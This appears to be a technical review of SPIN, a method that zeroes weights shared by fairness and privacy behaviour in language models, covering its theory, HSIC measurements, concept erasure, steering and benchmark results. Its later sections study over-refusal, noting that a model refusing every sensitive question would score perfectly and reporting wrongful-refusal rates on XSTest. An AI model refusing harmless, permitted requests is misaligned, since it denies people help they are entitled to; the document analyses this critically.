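The identity's extra terms are never negative, whatever Z1 and Z2 are, so dropping any component from a representation can never raise the mutual information. This result is more general than the theorem. Dropping a component can also strictly lower the mutual information even when that component is not shared. For example, if X and Y are again separate flips, Z1 records whether they match, and Z2 is a constant, then I(Z1;Y|X) is 1 bit. Dropping Z1 removes that bit, even though the privacy representation has no counterpart to Z1.

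In the three-coin example, the theorem correctly identifies Z as the source of the dependence, since dropping X alone would leave the mutual information at 1 bit. But this is no reason to think Z is harmful. Z might record whether a question is about a real person, which is information a model needs both to avoid stereotypes and to protect private data. Removing it would lower the mutual information by exactly as much as removing useless noise.

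A useless model can also have low mutual information. If we delete everything, the model has the same representation for every question, so the entropies and the mutual information are all zero. Whether lower mutual information is desirable depends on the two variables. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), a later paper from SPIN's first author, considers the mutual information between the model's internal representation and the correct answer. In that case, higher mutual information is associated with a lower probability of error.

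The theorem also does not match the trade-off that motivated it. The proposed explanation of the trade-off is that, during training, two goals require different changes to the same weights. Mutual information does not measure that conflict, because two representations can depend on each other strongly when they respond to the same facts in the same way. SPIN is also training-free, so there are no conflicting updates for it to prevent.

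Qian and colleagues link the theorem to language models through the proposition that mutual information is lower in a model "where fairness and privacy-related representations are decoupled" than in the original model. But they use "decoupling" to mean a reduction in mutual information, so the proposition is true by definition. It does not establish that zeroing shared weights decouples anything, and they treat that as a question for experiment.

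### Why removing a neuron is not like deleting an entry

The theorem applies to a representation that is a list, (X, Z1), from which we can delete an entry. A feed-forward neuron's output is instead one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, and removing a term from a sum can expose information that the term was masking.

Let S, N, E1 and E2 be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is U = S + N + E1 on fairness questions and V = S − N + E2 on privacy questions. N is the contribution of a shared neuron that pushes the two representations in opposite directions, as a gated neuron can. S contributes +1 to the covariance of U and V, and N contributes −1, so the covariance is zero. Since U and V are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent.

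If we remove the shared neuron, U becomes S + E1 and V becomes S + E2. Each has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation ρ is 0.5. The mutual information of two jointly Gaussian variables is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

which comes to about 0.21 bits. Removing a shared component has raised the mutual information from zero.

| Coordinate on fairness questions | Coordinate on privacy questions | Correlation | Mutual information |
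|---|---|---|---|
| S + N + E1 | S − N + E2 | 0 | 0 bits |
| S + N + E1 | S + N + E2 | 0.67 | 0.42 bits |
| S + E1 (N removed) | S + E2 (N removed) | 0.5 | 0.21 bits |

When the neuron shifts both representations in the same direction, removing it halves the mutual information, as Qian and colleagues would expect. So the effect of removing a neuron depends on how its contributions combine with the rest of the residual stream, which SPIN does not check when selecting neurons.

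SPIN's use of single weights further weakens the connection between the argument and the method. A weight has the same value for every question, so it cannot be Z1 or Z2, which have to vary. The product of the weight and its input does vary, but it is again one term in a sum. A high score on both datasets shows that the weight is important for both kinds of answer, but not that its contributions on fairness questions and privacy questions vary together, as the condition I(Z1;Z2|X,Y) > 0 requires.

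### How HSIC measures dependence

The theorem does not determine how SPIN changes the mutual information, so someone has to measure it. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) calls this problem "notoriously challenging" for finite samples. The simplest approach is to divide the space into cells and count the data points in each. Two vectors of ten coordinates each, with two bins per coordinate, give more than a million cells. The vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model have several thousand coordinates.

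Qian and colleagues therefore used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. HSIC compares similarities. It starts from n pairs (x_i, y_i), where here x_i would be the model's representation of a fairness question and y_i its representation of a privacy question. A kernel turns the distance between two representations into a similarity between 0 and 1:

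k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ determines how far apart two representations can be and still count as similar. The similarities among the x's form an n-by-n matrix K, and those among the y's form a matrix L. The estimate is

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. Multiplying by H on both sides centres a matrix, so that every row and column averages zero. The formula amounts to centring K and L, multiplying their matching entries, adding up the products and dividing by (n − 1)². The result is high if questions i and j tend to have similar fairness representations whenever they have similar privacy representations.

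Suppose there are four pairs, in which fairness questions 1 and 2 have identical representations, as do 3 and 4, and the two groups are so far apart that their similarity is practically 0. Centring turns the ones in K into ½ and the zeros into −½. If the privacy questions form the same groups, each of the 16 products is ¼, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the privacy questions are instead grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, half of the products are ¼ and half are −¼, so HSIC is 0. Both cases can contain the same eight representations, paired differently.

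With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC (the value for unlimited data) is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it is a good way to detect dependence. But HSIC can change without mutual information changing, and vice versa. For example, doubling every coordinate of every representation doesn't change mutual information, because we can undo the doubling exactly, but it does change HSIC unless we also double the kernel width σ.

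### SPIN's measurement on four models

Qian and colleagues measured HSIC in the final layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama2-7B-Chat, before and after applying SPIN. They used questions from two categories of Salad-bench, a set of questions for safety testing: "unfair representation" and "privacy infringement". With the kernel width σ set to 50, HSIC fell in all four models. It also fell at the other widths they tried, up to 400. They conclude that SPIN decouples fairness and privacy in the models' representations.

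HSIC requires pairs, but the two categories are separate lists, and there is no obvious reason to match a particular fairness question with a particular privacy question. Qian and colleagues do not say how they matched them. If they drew the questions independently, the model's representations of them would also be independent, because each representation is a function of its question. The mutual information and the true HSIC would then be zero both before and after the edit, and the strict inequality in the proposition could not hold. If they instead matched the questions in file order, some dependence could exist, for instance because both files group questions by source. The result would then depend partly on the order of questions in the files.

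An estimate from a finite sample is usually above zero even when the variables are independent. In the four-pair example, a random matching puts the two groupings in agreement one time in three, so the average HSIC over all matchings is 0.15. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, derived the expected value for n independent pairs:

expected HSIC = (1/n) (1 − s_x)(1 − s_y)

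Here s_x is the average similarity between two independently drawn x's, and s_y is the same for the y's. (Their estimate divides by n² and SPIN's by (n − 1)², but the difference is small in large samples.) With 500 pairs and average similarities of 0.5, the expected value is 0.0005. If an edit makes representations more alike within each category and raises both averages to 0.6, the expected value falls by 36%, to 0.00032, even though the dependence hasn't changed.

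Trying several kernel widths does not rule this out. Suppose, for simplicity, that any two fairness representations are 100 units apart, as are any two privacy representations, and that an edit shrinks all these distances to 90.

| Kernel width σ | (1 − s_x)(1 − s_y) at distance 100 | (1 − s_x)(1 − s_y) at distance 90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.748 | 0.643 | −14% |
| 400 | 0.00095 | 0.00062 | −34% |

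The estimate falls at both widths, although the edit changes only the scale. SPIN may well make representations more alike, since the edited models use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" more often and the final layer is closest to the output. This is a guess, because Qian and colleagues do not report average similarities, but it would explain the fall in all four models even if nothing was decoupled.

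### Checks that would settle the question

A permutation test would show whether there was any dependence to remove. The researcher keeps the fairness questions in order, shuffles the privacy questions many times, and recomputes HSIC after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between paired questions but leaves the similarities within each list unchanged, so the shuffled values show how large HSIC gets by chance. If the unshuffled value is higher than at least 95% of them, the two lists are probably dependent. Running the test on both the original and the edited model would distinguish a fall in dependence from a fall in the HSIC expected by chance.

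Gretton and colleagues demonstrated the test on debates from the Canadian parliament. They paired English paragraphs with either their French translations or random French paragraphs on the same topic. Using a kernel that compares short strings of characters, the permutation test detected the dependence between translations every time with only ten pairs. It also detected dependence in 5% to 9% of the random pairings, close to the intended rate of 5%. A faster approximation that replaces the shuffles with a formula missed the dependence every time at that sample size.

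If the fairness and privacy questions are unrelated, the permutation test should find no dependence in either model. A meaningful measurement would need matched questions, such as a request for a stereotype about someone and a request for the same person's address. Their representations would probably be dependent, since both contain information about the same person. But the model may need that information, so even a real fall in HSIC could mean that the edit has damaged the model.

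The second check is to zero the same number of random weights in the same matrices, as a matched control, and measure HSIC again. Qian and colleagues included random weights when they tested SPIN's effect on behaviour, but they do not report HSIC for them. It would also help to zero weights that score highly on fairness alone or privacy alone. If those edits lowered HSIC as much as removing shared weights does, the fall would not be evidence for removing shared weights in particular.

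### Concept erasure with a guarantee

Concept erasure has a related aim but a more precise target. The researcher chooses a concept, labels examples by it, and edits the representation so that a certain kind of predictor can no longer recover the label. Here the pairing is natural because each representation comes with its own label. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear predictors. The edited representation X′ has to satisfy

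Cov(X′, Z) = 0

where Z is the label. For a label with two values, this means that both groups have the same average representation. No linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance. Some earlier methods approached the problem as a contest. In RLACE, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, a linear predictor tries to recover the concept while a linear edit tries to prevent it. LEACE has an explicit formula instead:

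r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, Σ is the covariance matrix and Σ^(+½) is the (pseudo)inverse of its square root. From right to left, the formula centres x, rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, uses P to pick out the part related to the label, and converts that part back to the original scale. The edit then subtracts it. For a two-valued label, all this reduces to subtracting some multiple of δ, the difference between the two group averages:

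r(x) = x − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 4, and their covariance is 2. The two groups are equally common, and their averages differ by δ = (2, 0). The obvious edit is to set the first coordinate to zero, as in ablating a neuron. LEACE instead replaces it with its best linear estimate from the second coordinate, which is half of that coordinate, so (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). This estimate is safe to keep because the second coordinate has the same average in both groups. The average squared change is 3 for LEACE and 4 for zeroing.

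LEACE needs labels only to fit the edit. If the label is also available for each new input, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make a smaller change by subtracting only what the label predicts. In the example, it shifts one group by (−1, 0) and the other by (1, 0), so the average squared change is 1.

If we replace the Gaussian kernel in HSIC with a linear one, k(x_i, x_j) = x_i · x_j, the true HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of the two variables. LEACE makes this sum exactly zero for the representation and the label. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC may still be positive, because the representations of groups with different labels can differ in ways other than their averages.

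*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses several such limits. For a two-valued concept, LEACE removes at most one direction. LEACE's linear guarantee also does not cover ranking measures such as AUROC. Suppose a linear score is always 0 in one group and takes the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 equally often in the other. The averages are equal, but a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first 75% of the time. Differences within subgroups can also survive. If one group scores higher on medical questions and lower on legal ones, the differences may cancel overall and leave LEACE nothing to remove, but a predictor that looks only at medical questions can still tell the groups apart. Other methods aim to make the representation fully independent of the concept. SPLINCE keeps LEACE's linear guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the label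 of a task the model still has to perform.

LEACE's guarantee covers what a linear predictor can recover from one representation, but it does not ensure that the model's answers improve. Researchers can still state exactly what LEACE has removed and check it, but they cannot do this for SPIN until someone specifies how the questions are paired.

### Designing an edit from a target distribution

Information theory can also guide an edit towards a desired behaviour. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, developed a method called DESSIRT that uses sparse-autoencoder features to construct a steering vector. The method begins with two sets of text: an anchor set that represents the model's current state and a target set that shows the desired behaviour. For each feature i, Morise records the fraction of activations on which it fires (is non-zero),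 giving p_A for the target and p_B for the anchor. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is

j_i = H_b((p_A + p_B)/2) − ½ H_b(p_A) − ½ H_b(p_B)

where H_b(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is also a mutual information. If a fair coin decides which set a text comes from, j_i is the number of bits that the feature's firing reveals about the coin. A feature that fires 90% of the time on one set and 10% on the other gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the same as the bad phone line. A feature that fires equally often on both gives 0.

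DESSIRT adds up the divergences of all features and looks for a vector that reduces the anchor's total divergence from the target. The total ignores overlap between features, so it is not itself a mutual information. For example, two features that always fire together at the rates above would add 1.06 bits to the total, although a coin flip contains only 1 bit of information.

To predict the effect of a small vector v, Morise assumes that each feature's firing rate p changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the alignment between v and the direction the feature responds to. The rates of features that almost always or almost never fire therefore hardly change. Under this assumption, the total divergence is a quadratic function of how much the vector draws on each feature. The algorithm adds features one at a time, choosing the one that reduces this function most. A second divergence measures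 how far the vector would push the model away from a reference collection, such as general text, and the algorithm skips features that exceed a set limit on this divergence. The autoencoder is needed only to design the vector.

Morise tested this on a task in which the model had to ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Another language model judged which type each output was. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering at layer 31 produced the intended type more often than prompting did for five of the seven types. For questions about the scope of a claim, the rates were 92.5% with steering and 25.5% with a prompt, but for questions about criteria they were 80% and 97.5%. A simpler method that chooses features by their normalised difference in activation did worse than DESSIRT at the same layer on five types, equally well on one and better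 on one. For each type, Morise reported the best result over a range of steering strengths and budgets, which gave steering an advantage over prompting.

Morise also checked whether the vector changed the divergence as intended. When it was added at layer 16 of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct for a single token, the divergence from the target varied smoothly with the vector's strength, following a rough parabola. The same pattern appeared at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31, and the strength that brought the model closest to the target was similar across layers. The effect on the next token was small, so the vector has to be added at every step.

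In a separate experiment, Morise used DESSIRT to make Llama's answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) more like harmless responses and less like harmful ones. A version that used only the slope of the divergence had the highest overall safety score of the steering methods compared. Four of its ten most influential features fired on text about safety or on phrases that signal agreement or refusal. The other six, which a search for obviously safety-related features would probably have missed, fired mostly on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "Thank you for sharing".

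## Experiment: suppressing shared weights to improve fairness and privacy together

The doubts about the theorem and the HSIC measurements leave open whether SPIN improves a model's answers. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) first posted the method as *DEAN*, and Qian and colleagues published it as SPIN at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested it on two lists of questions from Salad-bench. The fairness questions invite the model to insult or stereotype people, and the privacy questions ask for things like a stranger's home address. MD-Judge, a language model trained to evaluate answers, decides whether each answer is acceptable. The fairness score is the fraction of fairness questions with an acceptable answer, and the privacy score is the same fraction for privacy questions.

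### What privacy training did to fairness

The team first trained three models on 1,000 privacy questions with good answers. They used either full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or LoRA, which trains small extra matrices that can later be merged into the model.

| Model | Fairness, original | Fairness, full fine-tuning | Fairness, LoRA | Privacy, original | Privacy, full fine-tuning | Privacy, LoRA |
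|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.668 | 0.365 | 0.558 | 0.741 | 0.827 | 0.769 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.623 | 0.529 | 0.493 | 0.664 | 0.781 | 0.750 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 0.550 | 0.451 | 0.363 | 0.376 | 0.490 | 0.397 |

Privacy rose and fairness fell in all six cases. With full fine-tuning, Qwen2 gained 9 points on privacy and lost 30 on fairness.

Qian and colleagues attribute the drop in fairness to units that serve both behaviours. A simpler possibility is that fairness fell because the team trained the model further, largely regardless of the examples' privacy content. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training.

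Some of the team's own results fit this explanation. They repeated the training with 1,000 fairness examples added, all with good answers. Fairness partly recovered in four of the six cases. But it fell further with LoRA on Qwen2, from 0.558 to 0.445, and with full fine-tuning on Vicuna, from 0.451 to 0.405. In all six cases the model still scored lower on fairness than before any training. A conflict with the privacy examples could have caused this, but so could general damage from fine-tuning.

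A control with the same amount of training on unrelated text would help to separate the two. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng and colleagues ran such a control, using mathematics problems, for four cases in which a defence against one risk had increased another. The mathematics training lowered the second risk in two cases. It raised that risk by 10% and 20% in the other two, where the defences had raised it by 36% and 56%. So ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of such an effect, but not all. None of the four cases concerned privacy training and fairness, and Qian and colleagues report no control of this kind.

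### How SPIN selects its weights

SPIN needs three sets of question-answer pairs. The fairness and privacy sets come from BeaverTails, a public collection in which human annotators labelled answers as safe or unsafe. The team kept pairs with safe answers that contained a keyword, such as "stereotype" or "religion" for fairness and "personal information" for privacy. Three annotators then checked these pairs, and the team sampled 1,000 for each behaviour from those all three accepted. The third set is 128 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, excluding safety-related ones.

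The algorithm then treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Score every weight on each of the three sets, using the weight-times-gradient score described earlier.
2. For each set, list the highest-scoring fraction r of the weights.
3. Keep the weights that are on both the fairness list and the privacy list.
4. Drop any that are also on the general list, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose the fairness list contains weights A, B, C and D, the privacy list B, C, D and E, and the general list D, F, G and H. The fairness and privacy lists share B, C and D. D is also on the general list, so SPIN zeroes only B and C.

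The real lists are very short. In Mistral-7B, each feed-forward matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 5.87 × 10⁷. Qian and colleagues set r to 5 × 10⁻⁷, so each list contains

5 × 10⁻⁷ × 5.87 × 10⁷ ≈ 29 weights

The figure they give for SPIN, about 30 suppressed weights per matrix, is a maximum. SPIN would reach it only if the fairness and privacy lists were identical and the general list contained none of the same weights. With three feed-forward matrices in each of 32 layers, the maximum for the whole model is about 2,800 weights out of 7 billion.

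Any overlap between such short lists is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random lists of 29 weights from the same matrix would share 0.00001 weights on average. But a weight can be on both lists without being specific to fairness or privacy. Some weights may matter for almost any text, and they would score highly on all three sets. The general list should include these weights, but it is also limited to 29, so SPIN can still zero a weight that ranks 30th out of 58.7 million on general text.

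### Results on four models

Qian and colleagues compared SPIN with four kinds of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning; LoRA; DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the size of the weights from their direction; and ReFT, which trains small changes to the model's internal representations. For training, all four used the same 2,000 fairness and privacy examples that SPIN used for scoring. Each cell gives fairness first, then privacy.

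| Method | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.668 / 0.741 | 0.623 / 0.664 | 0.550 / 0.376 | 0.739 / 0.750 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.542 / 0.790 | 0.557 / 0.779 | 0.405 / 0.530 | 0.548 / 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.445 / 0.766 | 0.506 / 0.747 | 0.386 / 0.487 | 0.577 / 0.616 |
| DoRA | 0.439 / 0.779 | 0.470 / 0.705 | 0.378 / 0.470 | 0.578 / 0.620 |
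| ReFT | 0.354 / 0.799 | 0.285 / 0.556 | 0.363 / 0.323 | 0.392 / 0.358 |
| SPIN | 0.750 / 0.845 | 0.634 / 0.715 | 0.578 / 0.441 | 0.775 / 0.843 |

SPIN is the only method that raised both scores, and it did so on all four models. The gains were largest on Qwen2. The abstract reports them as 12.2% for fairness and 14.0% for privacy relative to the original scores, which is 8.1 and 10.4 points in absolute terms. On Mistral, fairness rose by only 1.1 points.

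The published scores all correspond to whole numbers of answers if the test has 2,165 fairness questions and 657 privacy questions. If those totals are right, Mistral's 1.1-point gain on fairness is a net gain of 24 acceptable answers, from 1,349 to 1,373. That gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if fewer than about 150 verdicts changed in total. If 162 answers became acceptable and 138 stopped being so, for example, the difference could easily be luck. The gains on Qwen2, 176 answers on fairness and 68 on privacy, are too large for this kind of chance to explain.

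Full fine-tuning beat SPIN's privacy score by 6 points on Mistral and 9 on Vicuna, and LoRA also beat it on both models. On Llama2, all four kinds of fine-tuning lowered both the fairness and privacy scores. Qian and colleagues suggest that conflicts during optimisation may be responsible. But a trade-off would raise one score while lowering the other, so a fall in both looks more like general damage to the model's earlier safety training.

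Better-tuned baselines might have done less damage. For each fine-tuning method, the team used the same training settings on all models. For SPIN, they chose r partly from experiments with different settings, and gave Llama2 twice the value they used for the other three models. Those experiments also measured fairness and privacy awareness, so SPIN's scores may be slightly too high.

SPIN also worked on other sizes of model.

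| Model | Fairness before | Fairness after | Privacy before | Privacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.473 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.723 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 0.760 | 0.813 | 0.843 | 0.866 |

### Privacy and safety

The same method also works for safety and privacy. The team replaced the fairness examples with safety examples from BeaverTails and measured safety on Salad-bench questions about toxic content. Full fine-tuning on privacy alone lowered Qwen2's safety score from 0.672 to 0.450, and training on privacy and safety examples together lowered it further, to 0.414. SPIN raised Qwen2's safety from 0.672 to 0.719 and its privacy from 0.741 to 0.816. On Mistral, SPIN raised safety from 0.530 to 0.571 and privacy from 0.664 to 0.722. On Vicuna, it raised safety from 0.398 to 0.423 and privacy from 0.376 to 0.449.

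Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that suppressing shared weights is a general remedy for trade-offs. But privacy scores rose whether SPIN intersected the privacy list with a fairness list or a safety list, so it may have zeroed the same weights in both experiments. Comparing the two sets would show whether the weights SPIN finds are specific to each pair of behaviours.

### Harmful examples and small datasets

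In one experiment, Qian and colleagues replaced the good answers in the fairness and privacy datasets with harmful ones, such as an unfair reply to an unfair question. Fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to give harmful answers, but SPIN still improved fairness and privacy. The researchers attribute this to SPIN using the data only to locate weights, without teaching the model to imitate the answers.

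This is a practical advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the scoring formula. In the version without the absolute value, SPIN should select weights whose removal makes the answers in the dataset more likely, and these answers are now harmful. In the version with the absolute value, the score does not depend on the direction of the change, so it does not predict an improvement with either kind of data. Perhaps the model improves with both kinds because the selected weights affect any answer on these subjects, and disturbing them makes the model fall back on cautious stock phrases.

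SPIN also needs little data. Its results stayed about the same when the team cut the datasets to as few as 100 examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples made both fairness and privacy worse.

### Other ways to choose the weights

To test whether the choice of weights matters, Qian and colleagues replaced SPIN's score with three alternatives. One picks weights at random. The other two, Wanda and SparseGPT, come from research on pruning, which removes weights to make models smaller. Wanda's score for the weight in row i and column j is

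|W(i, j)| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of the j-th input to the matrix across the data. A weight of 0.2 on an input of size 50 scores 10, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 4 scores only 2. SparseGPT's score divides the squared weight by a term that depends on how the inputs vary together, so it also reflects how far other weights could compensate for the loss. Neither score uses the gradient of the loss.

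Suppressing randomly chosen weights did not improve both fairness and privacy. Choosing the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT scores did, though overall the improvement was smaller than with SPIN's own score. Qian and colleagues conclude that the general approach works and that gradients make the selection more accurate.

The random control is weak, however. Most weights in a large model have almost no individual effect, so zeroing 29 random ones out of 58.7 million is close to doing nothing. A stronger control would zero weights that score just as highly on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. This control is more important because Wanda also worked, even though it selects large weights on large inputs, regardless of whether they help the model give a fair or private answer. The other control suggested for HSIC, zeroing weights that rank highly for fairness alone or privacy alone, would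 be just as useful here.

### How many weights, and where

The team varied r from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. When they edited the feed-forward layers, alone or together with attention, performance improved slightly until r reached about 10⁻⁶. Beyond that, fairness, privacy and general capability all fell. For a matrix the size of Mistral's, an r of 10⁻⁶ allows edits to at most 59 weights, and 10⁻³ allows edits to at most 59,000, or 0.1% of the matrix.

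Editing only the attention matrices changed little at any value of r. Qian and colleagues infer that the model encodes fairness and privacy mainly in its feed-forward layers. But general capability also stayed about the same, so the same reasoning would imply that attention is unimportant for general capability, which is implausible. A simpler explanation is that the attention matrices can lose this many weights without much effect.

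### General capability and running time

Qian and colleagues tested the edited models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers academic and professional knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each cell gives the score before and after SPIN.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | Average of six benchmarks | Perplexity |
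|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.6984 → 0.6978 | 0.3125 → 0.3371 | 0.5385 → 0.5450 | 6.439 → 6.510 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.5905 → 0.5889 | 0.2902 → 0.2991 | 0.5276 → 0.5305 | 5.062 → 5.089 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 0.4872 → 0.4880 | 0.2277 → 0.2321 | 0.4717 → 0.4725 | 6.334 → 6.350 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.4532 → 0.4515 | 0.2924 → 0.2902 | 0.4818 → 0.4828 | 7.083 → 7.131 |

The averages rose slightly, but by too little to show a real improvement. Perplexity got worse in all four models, by between 0.3% and 1.1%, so the edit seems to make the models slightly worse at predicting text.

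The team also used two text-classification tests, on news topics and film reviews. The largest change was a 1.4-point fall for Llama2 on news topics. Vicuna scored 25% on the four news categories and 50% on the two review categories, both before and after the edit. Guessing would achieve the same scores, so these two tests could not have detected any damage to Vicuna.

Further tests measured the relevance of answers, faithfulness to a given text and the tendency to make things up. The average score rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points on three models and fell by 0.5 on Llama2. The largest single drop was on Llama2, from 0.919 to 0.893 on one of the two relevance tests. Qwen2's score fell almost as much, from 0.507 to 0.482, on questions that the accompanying text does not answer.

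SPIN took 26 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 for LoRA, 27 for ReFT, 41 for full fine-tuning and 49 for DoRA. SPIN needs no training, but this saves less time than it suggests because SPIN still has to compute gradients for every weight it scores.

### What the judge rewards

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on both lists, because all the questions are sensitive and a polite refusal is acceptable. A higher score could therefore mean either that the model has become better at recognising unfair questions or that it refuses more often.

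SPIN may increase refusals. Qian and colleagues counted phrases in Qwen2's answers and found that the edited model used "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. It also used more phrases that address the subject of the question, such as "is a stereotype" and "respect people's privacy".

Their sample answers show both patterns. When someone asked whether women are less intelligent than men, the edited model said no, because there is no evidence for this. But when someone asked it to name a "backward" race or ethnicity, it gave the wrong reason for refusing, saying that it could not discuss politics.

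Researchers could test whether the edited model refuses too much by asking it harmless questions. The XSTest benchmark contains questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Qian and colleagues cite research on over-refusal but did not run such a benchmark. They describe refusing out of mere sensitivity as the lowest of three levels of capability, below awareness and understanding, and say that telling the levels apart is still an open problem. The results on question-answering benchmarks are somewhat reassuring, but few of those questions resemble the ones SPIN is meant to affect.

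In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng and colleagues used XSTest to test fairness and privacy defences that change a model's weights. In the 12 models they modified themselves, the change in the rate of wrongful refusals ranged from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, relative to the original rate. The rate rose much more in some publicly released models, and roughly doubled in a version of Llama 2 trained to forget sensitive data. The defences tested did not include SPIN, so its effect on how often models refuse harmless questions remains unknown.

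A permanent edit also applies in every conversation. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) criticises permanent removal of neurons because the model cannot adapt when the context changes, and proposes reversible masks instead. The criticism applies less strongly to SPIN, which cuts single connections and leaves every neuron in place. But SPIN's edit still applies when, for example, a user has a good reason to ask for personal information.

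Every fairness and privacy score also depends on MD-Judge alone. Its developers, who created Salad-bench, found it more accurate than GPT-4 on several safety tests. One of them, Jing Shao, is also an author of the SPIN paper. That is no reason to distrust the results, but a second judge or a sample of human ratings would make them more convincing. At least one verdict looks questionable. When asked why a certain group of people look "weird", the original Qwen2 said that cultural biases had shaped perceptions of beauty and race, and MD-Judge marked this answer as unacceptable.

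The sample answers give another reason to doubt the baseline. Chat models expect special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without them, a model may continue the text instead of replying. The original Qwen2 often did this. The question about "backward" people lacked a question mark, and the model added one and then kept repeating a single sentence in the user's voice. This suggests, but does not prove, that the team left out the markers. If they did, the original models may have scored lower than they would in normal use, and part of SPIN's gain may come from making them respond as assistants again. Repeating the test with the markers would settle this.

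A higher privacy score does not mean that the model protects data better. When asked for a judge's credit card number, the original Qwen2 gave 4111 1111 1111, the start of a well-known dummy number for testing payment systems. The reply was inappropriate but revealed no private data. Qian and colleagues distinguish responding properly to such requests from protecting training data.

The two privacy measures can move in opposite directions. Meng and colleagues applied a safety defence called Safe Unlearning to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model's risk score on direct requests for private information fell by 31%, but its leakage score, measured by trying to extract real email addresses it might have memorised, rose by 13%.

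### Evidence from newer models

No independent team appears to have published a replication of SPIN or a test of it on models newer than those in the original experiments, which date from 2023 and 2024. *Fairness Pruning* tests a related method on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The method zeroes 1 to 40 whole neurons that respond differently when a prompt mentions a different demographic group. With 40 neurons removed, the models kept 99.49% of their performance on general benchmarks. The method selects neurons for bias alone, so the paper does not test the idea of removing shared units.

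Other researchers have checked whether the trade-off itself appears in newer models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng and colleagues tested two privacy methods, both meant to make a model forget particular information, on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. NPO trains the model to avoid the answers it should forget, and RMU disrupts the internal representations linked to them. Across 15 usable before-and-after comparisons, fairness got significantly worse in five and significantly better in six.

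The result can even depend on the measure. After NPO, Llama-3.2-1B agreed with stereotypes 23% less often, but it failed to refuse questions based on stereotypes more than twice as often.

The reverse effect was much more consistent. Methods designed to improve fairness made privacy significantly worse in 14 of 17 comparisons and better in only two. Qian and colleagues did not train models for fairness alone, so they would not have seen this.

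*Defenses at Odds* examines what happens when a developer first makes a model fairer and then trains it for privacy. Meng and colleagues express the damage as the fraction of the first improvement that the second step undoes:

regression = (risk after both steps − risk after the first step) / (original risk − risk after the first step)

If the fairness method lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.20 and privacy training then raises it to 0.22, the regression is 0.2. A negative value means that the second step improved fairness further.

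The experiment tested two fairness methods, each followed by NPO or RMU, on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models, for a total of 24 combinations. Privacy training undid some of the fairness gain in 13 combinations and added to it in 11. The largest loss was 39%, on Gemma 7B. On Llama 3 8B, privacy training improved fairness in all four combinations. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the small differences may be noise.

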